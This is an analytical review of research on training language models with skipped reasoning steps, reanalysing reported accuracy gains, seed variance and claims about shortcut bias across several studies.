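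These explanations probably account for only part of the gain. On the hardest lists of turns, Llama 2 improved by almost ten points while writing about as many steps as before. Addition is a clearer example because phi-3-mini, unlike Llama 2, could learn this task from a cold start. After five rounds it solved 55.47% of the OOD-easy problems and 25.06% of the OOD-hard ones, both well above its warm-start scores. Complete-only training had left it at 5.39% on the OOD-hard problems, with a similar average number of steps (5.44, compared with 5.29 after the five rounds). The mixture seems to have made the model better at the steps it still wrote, perhaps because it had seen more than one way to solve the same problem.

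Liu and colleagues suggest that a model's own skipped solutions suit it better than hand-made ones. Llama 2's results on addition fit this suggestion. Its accuracy on OOD-easy problems was 0.14% with hand-made skips alone and rose to 14.36% after one round of self-generated skipping. Phi-3-mini's results on directions don't fit as well, because hand-made skips alone raised OOD-hard accuracy from 62.67% to 71.80%, and five rounds of self-generated skipping added only another two points.

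Training only on complete solutions doesn't stop a model from skipping steps. Llama 2 still left out steps on long algebra problems after such training, and the resulting answers were often wrong. Over the rounds of training, its shortened solutions became more accurate, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the model was learning when it could safely skip. This is a fair argument for the mixture, since a model that will skip steps on hard problems anyway may as well have practised doing it correctly.

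### More rounds and longer skips

Five rounds was a fairly arbitrary place to stop. Llama 2 made nearly all its progress on addition in the first round, with OOD-easy accuracy of 14.36% after one round and 13.97% after five. On the hardest directions problems, its accuracy first fell from 42.33% to 29.47%, then rose to 51.80% by the fifth round. Liu and colleagues think the early fall may reflect the switch from hand-made skips to the model's own. Some models did best in an intermediate round, and the researchers have no rule for deciding when to stop.

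They also ran phi-3-mini on algebra for nine rounds and let it skip up to four steps instead of two. Accuracy on the OOD-hard problems rose to just over 18%, compared with 11.13% after five rounds of the standard procedure. The average number of steps fell at first and then levelled off.

The training problems have at most five steps, so with up to four skips allowed, even the longest could have a one-line solution. Training on such solutions alone would be close to training on answers without reasoning, where the evidence for shortcuts is strongest. In this run, however, the complete solutions stayed in the training set, and accuracy on harder problems kept improving.

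The number of rounds and the limit on skipping changed together in this run, so either could explain the improvement. The run also covered only one model on one task, and the model still got more than four in five of the hardest problems wrong.

### Skipping across tasks

A model might also learn to skip steps on one task and then do so on another. Liu and colleagues tested this by training phi-3-mini on all three tasks at once. In the baseline, every solution was complete. In the comparison, two of the tasks also included solutions with exactly one step skipped, while the third had only complete solutions. The table gives the accuracy on that third task.

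| Task without skipped solutions | Test | All tasks complete-only | Skipped solutions in the other two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | in-distribution | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| | OOD-easy | 44.5% | 56.9% |
| | OOD-hard | 1.9% | 7.1% |
| Addition | in-distribution | 100.0% | 95.7% |
| | OOD-easy | 22.4% | 34.3% |
| | OOD-hard | 4.2% | 2.4% |
| Directions | in-distribution | 100.0% | 97.8% |
| | OOD-easy | 96.0% | 96.2% |
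| | OOD-hard | 75.8% | 80.0% |

Six of the nine scores rose. Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to skip steps carries over between tasks. But the number of steps in the third task barely changed in most of these tests, so the table gives more evidence that accuracy improved generally than that skipping carried over. The models given skipped solutions also had more training data, because the researchers added those solutions without removing any complete ones.

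Accuracy on familiar additions fell from 100% to 95.7%, and the average number of steps fell from 2.86 to 2.59. The model had apparently begun to skip steps in addition without having seen a correct two-digit step. This would count against the idea that complete solutions provide enough protection, because every addition in the training set had one. The fall in accuracy is small, and the table doesn't establish its cause, but it is consistent with a model that learned to skip steps in two other tasks and then did so in addition, where it couldn't yet do the larger steps.

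The algebra scores are also hard to interpret because the gains on harder problems came from models that hadn't properly learned the basic task. In this experiment, phi-3-mini got only about half of the familiar problems right, compared with 99.60% when it trained on algebra alone with the full training set.

### Shortcut bias and easy-to-hard generalization

Liu and colleagues conclude from their main results that the mixture avoids shortcut bias. They describe the skipped solutions as helpful additions to the training data, and argue that a model that had learned biased shortcuts would have done worse on the out-of-distribution (OOD) tests. They make this claim only for mixed data. In an algebra test without the complete solutions, OOD accuracy was lower.

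Later work has mostly treated the method as a way to save money. *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of efficient reasoning, lists it among techniques for shortening chains of thought and notes that the savings extend beyond the training distribution. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) groups it with other methods that shorten solutions over several rounds of fine-tuning. *Skip-Thinking* (2025) applies a similar method to small models. It removes one block of reasoning at a time, treats the block as essential if the model then gets the answer wrong, and keeps the full solutions in the training data.

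The other conclusion is about easy-to-hard generalization, where a model trained on easier problems gets better at harder ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that easy problems are more useful for this when they come with both complete and skipped solutions. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on easy problems does not seem to be enough on its own. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compares several ways of training models on small problems and tests them on larger ones of the same kind. Every method except plain SFT improved accuracy on the larger problems.

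Accuracy also depends on how much harder the new problems are. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorts problems from six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels and finds that training on one level helps less the further the test problems are from that level. The step-skipping models follow the same pattern. After five rounds of training on the mixture, phi-3-mini solved 99.90% of familiar algebra problems and 98.95% of those with eight or nine variables, but only 11.13% of those with ten or more. The mixture raised accuracy on these hardest problems from 4.05%, which supports the claim that it aids easy-to-hard generalization, but accuracy on them was still far lower than on the easier problems.

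## Do the accuracy gains rule out a shortcut?

Liu and colleagues infer from the accuracy of their mixed-data models on out-of-distribution (OOD) problems that the skipped solutions did not teach a shortcut. That inference holds only if the accuracy gains exceed chance variation and a shortcut would fail on the test problems. Even then, a shortcut may have lowered accuracy while something else raised it by more.

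### Gains and the spread between runs

The three training runs behind each headline score differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples. The figure after each ± below is the standard deviation over the three runs, taken from an appendix. The last column is the standard error of the gain, √((s₁² + s₂²)/3), where s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. With so few runs, a gain must be roughly three times its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

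| OOD-hard test | Complete-only | Mixed | Gain (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, Llama 2 | 7.94% ± 4.91 | 8.10% ± 1.26 | 0.16 | 2.9 |
| Addition, Llama 2 | 0.00% ± 0.00 | 4.75% ± 0.87 | 4.75 | 0.5 |
| Directions, Llama 2 | 42.00% ± 6.24 | 51.80% ± 4.21 | 9.80 | 4.3 |
| Algebra, phi-3-mini | 4.05% ± 2.11 | 11.13% ± 1.50 | 7.08 | 1.5 |
| Addition, phi-3-mini | 5.39% ± 1.90 | 14.98% ± 3.19 | 9.59 | 2.1 |
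| Directions, phi-3-mini | 62.67% ± 18.21 | 73.87% ± 4.17 | 11.20 | 10.8 |

Both models' gains on addition are clear, and so is phi-3-mini's gain on algebra. Llama 2's gain on algebra is less than one problem out of 420. The largest gain in the table, phi-3-mini's on directions, is about the size of its standard error. On the OOD-easy tests, only Llama 2's gains on algebra and addition are clear. So five of the twelve comparisons show clear gains, and none shows a clear loss.

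An average over three runs can also hide large differences between them. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small transformers on addition with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At many model sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't, although only the seed differed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) links sudden gains in ability to the moment when a model learns which earlier tokens to attend to. If outcomes split into two groups like this, an average of three runs mostly reflects how many landed in the better group.

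Phi-3-mini's results on directions could be a case of this. Two complete-only runs at about 73% and one at about 42% would give the reported average and standard deviation. Other combinations are possible, but at least one complete-only run must have scored 73% or more, which is about the average with mixed data. The largest spread was for phi-3-mini on OOD-easy additions, in the second round of the version without hand-made skips. The average was 38.50% and the standard deviation was 28.87, so the best and worst runs were at least 50 points apart.

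Zhao and colleagues trained their addition models from scratch. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) did the same and found that accuracy on longer additions varied considerably over five seeds with identical data. Fine-tuning results can also vary widely, even though every run starts from the same pretrained weights. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed by more than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study, while the length of the model's reasoning barely changed. Llama 2 showed the same pattern on the hardest directions problems, where complete-only runs had a standard deviation of 6.24 points in accuracy but only 0.29 in the number of steps. The evidence that mixed data shortens solutions is therefore stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

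Liu and colleagues avoid some of the usual sources of noise by using at least 420 problems per test and always taking the model's most probable next token, so the variation in their results comes from training. By comparison, *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from changing only the seed used during testing, on benchmarks with as few as 30 problems.

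### Round by round

This table gives average OOD-hard accuracy after each round, not just the final one. The last column is for phi-3-mini trained on addition from a cold start (without hand-made skips).

| Round | Algebra, Llama 2 | Algebra, phi-3-mini | Directions, Llama 2 | Addition, phi-3-mini (cold start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-only | 7.94% | 4.05% | 42.00% | 5.39% |
| 1 | 8.65% | 3.17% | 29.47% | 5.21% |
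| 2 | 5.88% | 5.40% | 40.67% | 4.83% |
| 3 | 6.03% | 9.92% | 41.53% | 9.04% |
| 4 | 8.57% | 10.16% | 44.33% | 25.35% |
| 5 | 8.10% | 11.13% | 51.80% | 25.06% |

Phi-3-mini's progress on algebra looks real, because it stayed near 10% or above from the third round on. Llama 2's algebra scores just wander.

The first round on directions counts against the claim that mixing is safe. Although the training set contained a complete solution to every problem, Llama 2's accuracy on the longest problems fell nearly to chance, while it still solved 100% of the familiar ones. It also wrote fewer steps on the longest problems, an average of 14.24 compared with 19.39 before, when a complete solution has at least 21. These results are what one would expect if the model had learned a shortcut.

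The fall is 2.4 times its standard error and the eventual gain is 2.3 times its own, so if the gain counts as evidence, the fall does too. The switch from hand-made skips to the model's own may have caused the fall, as Liu and colleagues suggest. Training on solutions that had faulty working but passed the filter by luck may also have caused it.

Accuracy recovered in later rounds, so a temporary fall doesn't mean that mixed data leaves a lasting shortcut. But someone who had stopped after one round would have concluded the opposite of what Liu and colleagues did after five.

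### Longer training

Mixed data contains more solutions than complete-only data, so two passes through it (two epochs) involve more training updates. To test whether this explains the gains, Liu and colleagues trained on the complete solutions for more epochs. The scores below are evidently Llama 2's, since phi-3-mini never scored near zero on the easier additions.

| Task | Training data | Updates | OOD-easy | OOD-hard |
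|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | complete-only, 4 epochs | 2,900 | 89.7% | 4.5% |
| | complete-only, 5 epochs | 3,600 | 84.9% | 2.4% |
| | mixed, 2 epochs | 3,300 | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Addition | complete-only, 5 epochs | 1,800 | 0% | 0% |
| | complete-only, 6 epochs | 2,200 | 0% | 0% |
| | mixed, 2 epochs | 2,000 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| Directions | complete-only, 3 epochs | 800 | 91.2% | 43.2% |
| | complete-only, 4 epochs | 1,000 | 91.0% | 34.8% |
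| | mixed, 2 epochs | 1,000 | 90.4% | 56.2% |

Extra epochs didn't improve accuracy on addition, and they mostly lowered it on the hardest problems in the other two tasks. This is good evidence that longer training alone doesn't produce the gains.

The algebra comparison is weaker than it looks. The 14.3% doesn't match the 8.10% average that the main results report for the same kind of model. Three runs with that average and a standard deviation of 1.26 can't include one above 10%, so the 14.3% must come from elsewhere, and Liu and colleagues don't explain the difference. The extra epochs also took the complete-only model past its peak accuracy. It scored 7.94% after the standard two epochs, and the mixed-data average is no improvement on that.

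Extra epochs also repeat the same solutions, whereas the mixed set gives the model new ones. Liu and colleagues describe the method as a way to make the answers more diverse. A stricter comparison would add a second complete, model-written solution to each problem, so that only the skipping differed.

Training on a model's own output can improve accuracy on harder problems even when no steps are skipped. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written in reverse. They then had each model answer slightly longer sums, added those answers to the training data, and repeated this one digit at a time. Accuracy stayed near perfect up to 100 digits. Their method doesn't directly explain Liu and colleagues' gains, because it adds harder problems,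 while step-skipping reuses the original ones. But their result means that an experiment has to separate the effect of self-generated data from the effect of skipped steps before crediting either.

### Fewer steps, fewer errors

The gains may also come from having fewer places to make a mistake. If each of seven steps is correct 95% of the time, the chance that all seven are correct is 0.95⁷ = 0.70. With four larger steps, each correct only 93% of the time, that chance rises to 0.93⁴ = 0.75.

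Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off in *When More is Less* by training small GPT-2 models on long sums, using solutions that did different numbers of additions per step. On sums with 24 additions, the model was right 68% of the time when it took 24 steps, 89% when it took 12 and 96% when it took five. Accuracy falls again when the steps become too large for the model. *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also derives a best number of steps from theory. Neither result involves a model learning to reason better. A gain from shorter solutions could even hide some loss of accuracy caused by a shortcut.

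The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for phi-3-mini on algebra. The complete-only model averaged 10.01 steps on the hardest problems and got 4.05% of them right. If every step were equally reliable, that would imply an accuracy of about 73% per step. At that accuracy, the mixed-data model's average of 7.98 steps would give a score of 7.8%. Its actual score was 11.13%, so fewer steps could account for about half of the gain.

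This is a rough estimate because it assumes that steps are independent and that merged steps are as reliable as single ones. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether accuracy stays constant across steps. Models received a list of words with numerical values and had to keep a running total. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step but made at least one error within 15 turns more than half the time. Models became less accurate later in the task even when the researchers replaced their earlier answers with correct ones, and less accurate still when the earlier answers contained mistakes. The last steps of a long solution may therefore be the least accurate, in which case shortening it would help more than the simple formula predicts.

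Llama 2's algebra results also don't fit a constant error rate per step. Its complete-only accuracy on the OOD-easy problems was 85.91%, in an average of 4.79 steps, which implies that it got about 97% of steps right. At that rate, it should have solved 69% of the hardest problems, where it averaged 11.57 steps, but it solved 7.94%. The steps must have become much harder for it, perhaps because of the extra variables and unfamiliar symbols.

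Phi-3-mini's cold-start results on addition are the best evidence that the benefit goes beyond having fewer steps. Its accuracy on the hardest sums rose from 5.39% to 25.06%, while its average number of steps fell only from 5.44 to 5.29. By the same calculation, that drop in steps would have raised accuracy to just 5.8%.

But different solutions can have a similar average number of steps. The test has 1,600 sums of two numbers with four to seven digits each. If it covers all sixteen combinations of lengths equally, a complete solution needs just over six column additions on average. The complete-only model averaged fewer and hadn't learned to merge columns, so it was probably leaving some out. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of failure in multiplication, where most wrong answers to longer problems were too short and often lacked one or more steps. Phi-3-mini might have merged columns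 instead of leaving them out and ended up with almost the same average.

### Training without the complete solutions

If complete solutions protect against shortcuts, removing them from the training data should make the model worse. Liu and colleagues tested this once, with phi-3-mini on algebra. They trained one model on the fifth-round mixture and another on only the skipped solutions in that mixture. The table also includes the model trained only on complete solutions, taken from the main results, and gives the average number of steps in brackets.

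| Training data | In-distribution | OOD-easy | OOD-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete-only | 99.60% (3.19) | 98.04% (6.16) | 4.05% (10.01) |
| Skipped-only | 98.70% (1.94) | 93.66% (4.97) | 7.86% (7.44) |
| Mixed | 99.90% (2.75) | 98.95% (5.60) | 11.13% (7.98) |

The mixture did best on all three tests. Liu and colleagues suggest that skipped solutions on their own lack the steps a model needs to fully understand the task, which could lead it to rely on harmful shortcuts.

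But the skipped-only model did better than the complete-only model on the hardest problems, solving about 33 of the 420 compared with 17. On the OOD-easy test, it got 88 more problems wrong than the complete-only model, out of 2,000. A shortcut that fails as problems get harder should have lowered accuracy most on the hardest test, but the skipped-only model did better there. The shortcut explanation is a conjecture, since Liu and colleagues don't identify any rule that the skipped-only model used.

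The trade-off between step size and number of steps explains the pattern fairly well. Judging by the scores on the OOD-easy test, about 99.7% of the complete-only model's steps were right, compared with 98.7% for the skipped-only model. When nearly every step is right, skipping one prevents few errors, and the less reliable steps add more errors than that. On the hardest test, the figures are about 73% and 71%, so the shorter solutions score higher. Wu and colleagues also found that larger steps worked better for longer sums.

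The skipped-only model also had less training data, which further weakens the test. Removing the complete solutions took away 5,770 examples, and nothing replaced them. It removed some problems altogether, because 462 of the algebra problems take just one step and so can't have a skipped solution. That might explain some of the errors on familiar problems. Liu and colleagues averaged three runs but give no standard deviation for the skipped-only model, so the difference of 16 problems on the hardest test may be partly due to chance.

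The ablation therefore supports using a mixture on this task. It doesn't show that complete solutions help by preventing shortcuts, because a larger and more varied training set could have the same effect.

### Checking the merged steps

For addition, Liu and colleagues also recorded how many digits Llama 2 added in each step and how often steps of each size were right. The growing accuracy of its merged steps is more direct evidence than the final scores, because luck could produce a right answer but would rarely produce so many correct merged additions.

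In the skipped solution to 3,909 + 641, the merged step 90 + 64 + 1 = 155 is a valid abbreviation, because adding two columns at once with the right carry always works. But one correct sum doesn't show that the model always follows that rule. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) describes an easier rule that language models seem to follow when they add three-digit numbers in one go. The hundreds digit depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The models usually got that carry right when the tens digits alone settled it, but often got it wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, because then the carry also depends on the ones column.

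A model that used this rule inside a merged step would still get 3,909 + 641 right, because 0 + 4 produces no carry with or without the 1 carried from the ones column. It would fail on 3,959 + 641, where the merged step is 95 + 64 + 1 = 160. Since 5 + 4 = 9, the tens column produces a carry only when the extra 1 is added. If the model ignored that 1 when deciding whether to carry, it would write 150 and end up with 4,500 instead of 4,600.

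Two random digits add up to 9 one time in ten. A model that guessed the carry in those cases would get about one merged step in twenty wrong. After five rounds, Llama 2 made mistakes on 0.83% of familiar sums while averaging 1.46 steps, so it probably wasn't guessing these carries for numbers of up to three digits. It made far too many mistakes on longer numbers to tell whether it was guessing there. Liu and colleagues report accuracy by the number of digits but don't separate the sums in which a carry passes through digits that add up to 9.

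Checking each step also misses errors of omission. In the complete-style solution to 3,909 + 641, every written addition is correct, but the model dropped a digit. This shortened procedure looks very much like a shortcut learned from three-digit sums, even though the model was trained on complete solutions. Since the complete-only model may itself use shortcuts, matching its accuracy doesn't show that a model trained on mixed data avoids them.

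### Scores near zero

A shortcut can't lower accuracy much when accuracy is already near zero. Llama 2 got none of the hardest additions right after complete-only training, so training on skipped solutions could not have lowered that score. Both models' algebra scores and phi-3-mini's addition score started below 8%. A faulty rule that gave the right answer to one hard problem in ten could raise scores that low.

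The OOD-easy tests are more useful for detecting damage because complete-only models scored high enough on algebra and directions, between 85.91% and 98.04%, for a large drop to be possible. Accuracy with mixed data was never more than 0.67 points lower. This is fairly good evidence against a shortcut that breaks down just beyond the training range, such as one that works for 10 turns but not for 15. It provides little evidence about shortcuts that fail only on longer problems or for reasons other than length.

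The model that Lin and colleagues trained from scratch on shuffled equations went wrong mainly on problems that subtract a variable. It would have scored high on any test with few of those problems, however large the test was. Detecting the shortcut required knowing which problems it would get wrong.

Liu and colleagues break down their results by the number of steps or digits, which can't reveal this kind of rule. They could instead group the algebra problems by where x appears, for instance, or count how often the wrong answers match what a particular shortcut would produce. More than 85% of the mixed-data models' answers to the hardest algebra and addition problems are wrong, and without these analyses we don't know why. Some models may have applied a shortcut, and others may have made a mistake while using the right method.

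## Does it matter which steps are missing?

The shortened solutions in Liu and colleagues' experiments were fairly safe. The researchers either merged steps by hand in a valid way, or let the model choose which steps to skip and checked its final answer. Textbook authors, by contrast, leave out whatever seems obvious to them, and some researchers have deleted steps at random. Models trained on these kinds of gaps usually do worse.

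### Keeping each step by chance

*Beyond In-Distribution Success*, first released in 2025 and published in 2026, compares training on answers alone, on complete chains of thought, and on chains in which each step had a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of being kept.

One of its tasks is path counting. A string of 0s and 1s marks positions as closed or open, and the model has to count the ways to reach the last position in moves of one, two or three places. The count for an open position is the sum of the three counts before it. If every position is open, two lines of the working are:

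- position 4: 1 + 2 + 4 = 7
- position 5: 2 + 4 + 7 = 13

Without the first line, the 7 in the second line comes from nowhere.

The second task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence, which is the most numbers one can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the last. The third is to work out linear equations from data and apply them. For example, if there are 6 condors when there is 1 cheetah, and 12 when there are 3, the rule is condors = 3 × cheetahs + 3, so 5 cheetahs go with 18 condors.

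The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on the first two tasks and fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small pretrained model, on the third. The table gives accuracy on familiar problems, then on OOD ones.

| Task | Training sizes | OOD size | Answers only | Complete chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path counting | 20 and 40 positions | 30 | 83%, then 21% | 100%, then 81% |
| Increasing subsequence | 4 and 16 numbers | 10 | 97%, then 14% | 99.5%, then 75% |
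| One equation | 2 and 4 variables | 3 | 49%, then 12.6% | 95%, then 90.5% |
| One to three equations | 2 variables with 1 equation, 4 with 3 | 3 with 2 | 39%, then 2% | 100%, then 95.9% |

On the first two tasks, the answers-only models look as if they had learned a shortcut, since they score well on familiar problems and poorly on others. On the equation tasks, they hadn't learned even the familiar problems.

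Training on chains with missing steps also hurts performance. Models trained with 70% of the steps did better on out-of-distribution (OOD) problems than models trained only on answers, but keeping only 30% or 50% of them lowered OOD accuracy. With 1,000 to 10,000 training examples, models trained on complete chains had OOD accuracy of 55% to 75%, while those with less supervision scored below 40%.

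All the out-of-distribution sizes lie between two training sizes, so the models never had to write a longer chain than they had practised. Liu and colleagues tested their models on problems longer than any in training, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* scored answers-only models on the final answer alone, but also counted intermediate values for models that wrote a chain. If every value had to be right, the complete-chain models faced a harder test, and their real advantage is larger than the reported one. If the score was an average over values, a model could get credit for a chain that ended in a wrong answer. A model that validly skipped a step might also lose marks for the missing values even if its final answer was right, which would exaggerate the harm from missing steps.

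### What random deletion teaches

When lines are deleted at random, the kind of step missing from one solution still appears in others, so the model sees examples of every kind. It mainly loses intact pairs of neighbouring lines. If each line is kept with probability p, a pair is kept with probability p², which is 49% at p = 0.7 and 9% at p = 0.3. Part of the harm may therefore come from having fewer useful examples.

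The model is also trained on different continuations of the same line. The next surviving line is the original next line with probability p, and the one after that with probability p(1 − p). At p = 0.3, these are 30% and 21%. The original next line is the most likely continuation, at least until near the end of a solution. A well-trained model that always wrote the most likely continuation would therefore write out most of the chain, even though it had seen hardly any complete ones. Even at p = 0.7, fewer than one in a thousand 20-line solutions would survive intact. The researchers report the accuracy of the partial-chain models but not how many lines those models wrote, so it is unclear whether they skipped steps or wrote them badly.

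Unlike random deletion, always removing the same kind of step prevents the model from ever seeing it. The researchers mention that they chose random deletion because removing a fixed portion of each chain significantly lowered OOD accuracy in preliminary tests.

Another experiment on the equation tasks left out only the lines that repeat the variables and equations needed for the next calculation. These lines compute nothing new, so a human editor might well cut them, but accuracy fell sharply without them. On the task with up to three equations, it fell from 97.4% to 43.6% on the training problems and from 94.7% to 12.6% on OOD ones. With a single equation, OOD accuracy fell from 95.2% to 55.8%.

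### A shortcut based on length

The first version of *Beyond In-Distribution Success* describes a shortcut that answers-only training might teach. If every training problem has either 20 or 40 positions, a transformer can tell the two lengths apart by spreading its attention evenly over the input. It can then use one set of position-by-position patterns for length 20 and another for length 40. This takes less capacity than memorising every question and answer, and it could work well on both training lengths, but the model has no suitable set of patterns for length 30.

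This would explain why the answers-only models failed between the training lengths. But the researchers constructed the shortcut in theory and didn't look for it inside a trained model. The published version omits the shortcut, and its abstract no longer includes the claim that these tasks inherently permit shortcuts.

The shortcut also depends on training with only two lengths. If the training data included every length from 20 to 40, a model would need a separate set of patterns for each, and the general rule might be easier to learn. Some of the gap between answers-only and complete-chain models may therefore come from the choice of lengths. The construction also covers only answers without steps, not chains with a few gaps.

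### Is the harm proved?

*Beyond In-Distribution Success* also offers a theorem about why complete chains help. The first 30 lines of working for a 40-position problem are exactly the working for the 30-position problem that it starts with. Complete solutions to long problems therefore contain complete solutions to shorter ones. The theorem defines coverage as the chance that the working for a test problem appears at the start of some training solution:

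coverage = m₂ / (m₃ × kⁿ),

where m₂ is the number of longer training problems, m₃ is the number of test problems, k is the number of possible input symbols and n is the test length. It then bounds the mismatch between training and test data, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are):

mismatch with chains ≤ (1 − coverage) × mismatch with answers only.

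The mismatch disappears with full coverage, but coverage in these experiments is tiny. Path counting has two input symbols and a test length of 30, so there are more than a billion possible inputs. Even ten million long training problems would cover less than 1% of them, and dividing by m₃ makes the figure even smaller. The bound therefore guarantees almost no reduction in mismatch, and it can't explain a rise in accuracy from 21% to 81%.

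A likelier explanation is that a model can reuse single steps. To write the next line in path counting, it needs only the last three counts and whether the position is open, however long the problem is. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a result of this kind. If a task takes T steps of k tokens each, then

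R ≤ (Bk / log 2) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T),

where R is the expected loss on the final answer, Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i when the earlier steps are correct, and B is the largest possible loss. A model that has learned each step well can solve the whole task without having seen a complete solution to it, provided the text it can see contains everything the next step needs. Liang and colleagues' experiments also found it crucial to keep track of the current state explicitly, which fits the damage from removing the repeated equations.

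Neither theorem proves that gaps do harm, though both allow for it. The coverage theorem is about complete chains. The researchers add in a remark that incomplete chains reduce coverage and so raise the upper bound on the mismatch, but the mismatch itself may not grow. Liang and colleagues' bound also gets looser when the training steps differ from the steps the task needs, as they would if many training solutions skipped a line.

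A second theorem in *Beyond In-Distribution Success* does give a formula for the damage. If l tokens of the chain are missing from training, accuracy is

(1 − ε)ˡ.

Under the theorem, accuracy would be 59% with ε = 0.1 and five missing tokens. But the theorem assumes that each omitted token becomes less likely by ε, which is the harm in question. It also assumes that only one sequence of tokens leads to the right answer, which rules out valid abbreviations. The case against missing steps therefore depends on the experiments.

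### Deleting lines from school mathematics

*Mind the Gap* tests random deletion on more ordinary problems. It reports that missing steps reduced accuracy by up to 27.83% in a preliminary experiment with Llama 3.1 8B. The training data was MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 solutions to reworked problems from sources such as GSM8K. The researchers randomly deleted one, two or three intermediate lines from each solution that had enough of them. They always kept the final line, which explains the answer. In another version they kept only that line.

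They then trained for 200 updates, testing on GSM8K after every ten. The last two columns of the table cover the ten tests from update 110 to update 200.

| Lines deleted | After 200 updates | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6% | 69.4% | 67.6–70.5% |
| One | 62.8% | 64.7% | 62.5–66.6% |
| Two | 60.4% | 56.4% | 48.8–61.8% |
| Three | 39.8% | 35.7% | 27.5–48.4% |
| All but the last | 13.7% | 16.1% | 13.7–17.7% |

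The 27.83 is the gap in percentage points between the first and fourth rows after 200 updates. Ten updates earlier, the gap was 41 points, because accuracy with three missing lines varied widely from one test to the next. The averages, which are more reliable, show losses of about 5, 13 and 34 points for one, two and three missing lines.

At the batch size *Mind the Gap* uses elsewhere, 200 updates cover only about 6% of the training set. Accuracy with complete solutions had levelled off by then, but longer training might still narrow the gap.

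The damage is large, but the model doesn't seem to have learned a shortcut. A shortcut would have worked on GSM8K problems, which are familiar to a model trained on MetaMathQA.

The models probably didn't fail for lack of knowledge either. Before any fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B solved 54% of the GSM8K problems when given four worked examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on solutions with three missing lines, it averaged 36%. Since it could evidently do many of the steps beforehand, it more likely copied the style of the solutions and stopped writing steps that it needed. The two scores come from slightly different test procedures, but that alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point gap.

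### Repairing the gaps that authors leave

Human authors don't omit steps at random. *Mind the Gap* gives the example of a solution to the problem of how many times someone must throw two eight-sided dice to be sure that some total comes up twice. The solution says that totals range from 2 to 16 and then gives the answer as 15 + 1 = 16, without explaining that there are 16 − 2 + 1 = 15 possible totals. The jump is valid and most mathematicians wouldn't notice it, but a reader who counted 16 − 2 = 14 totals would be confused.

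The researchers built a model called CoT-Bridge to repair such thought leaps. They took solutions of at least six steps from another data set, removed one to three steps from about 80% of them, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to find the gaps and write the missing steps. On test solutions with known deletions, 78% of the gaps CoT-Bridge marked were real. The researchers then ran it on NuminaMath, a collection of about 859,000 solutions from exams, competitions and online forums, and it added 1.6 million steps, nearly two per solution.

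Llama 3.1 8B averaged 43.87% over six mathematics tests after fine-tuning on the original NuminaMath, and 49.74% after fine-tuning on the repaired version.

| Test | Original | Repaired | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.86% | 85.97% | 1.11 |
| MATH500 | 51.45% | 56.80% | 5.35 |
| GaoKao 2023 | 49.03% | 54.42% | 5.39 |
| MathOdyssey | 36.56% | 40.76% | 4.20 |
| OlympiadBench | 21.30% | 24.85% | 3.55 |
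| AMC23 | 20.00% | 35.63% | 15.63 |

AMC23 has only 40 problems, so its gain amounts to about six more correct answers, but it accounts for 44% of the total improvement because the average gives each test equal weight. The other five tests still improved by 3.9 points on average. Repair also raised Llama's average on five logical reasoning tests from 52.61% to 55.60%, so the benefit wasn't limited to mathematics.

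### Is it the missing step or the extra text?

Filling the gaps also makes the solutions longer, and the added text comes from a mathematics model further trained on detailed solutions. That text could have helped Llama even if no steps had been missing.

The researchers tested part of this by adding steps at random places instead. They used a second model, trained to write a missing step when told where it belongs. The table gives the change in average accuracy for three combinations of model and data.

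| Model and data | Random places | Detected gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MetaMathQA | −0.03 | +1.35 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MetaMathQA | +1.82 | +3.36 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, NuminaMath | +0.64 | +3.39 |

Adding steps at detected gaps worked better each time than adding them at random places, which suggests that placement matters. But random insertion can put a redundant line between two steps that already fit together, and that clutter may itself do harm, so the comparison could make placement look more important than it is. For Llama on NuminaMath, where repair gave its largest gain, random insertion also did well on the contest problems. It raised the AMC23 score by 13.75 points, nearly as much as repair did, and the OlympiadBench score by 4.85 points, more than repair did.

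Repair also helped when a model had written the original solutions. When the researchers generated solutions with Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model than the one that filled the gaps, repair raised average accuracy from 55.23% to 58.25%. The gains therefore don't depend on replacing human writing with a model's. But they could still come from adding text in the style of a mathematics specialist rather than from closing the gaps.

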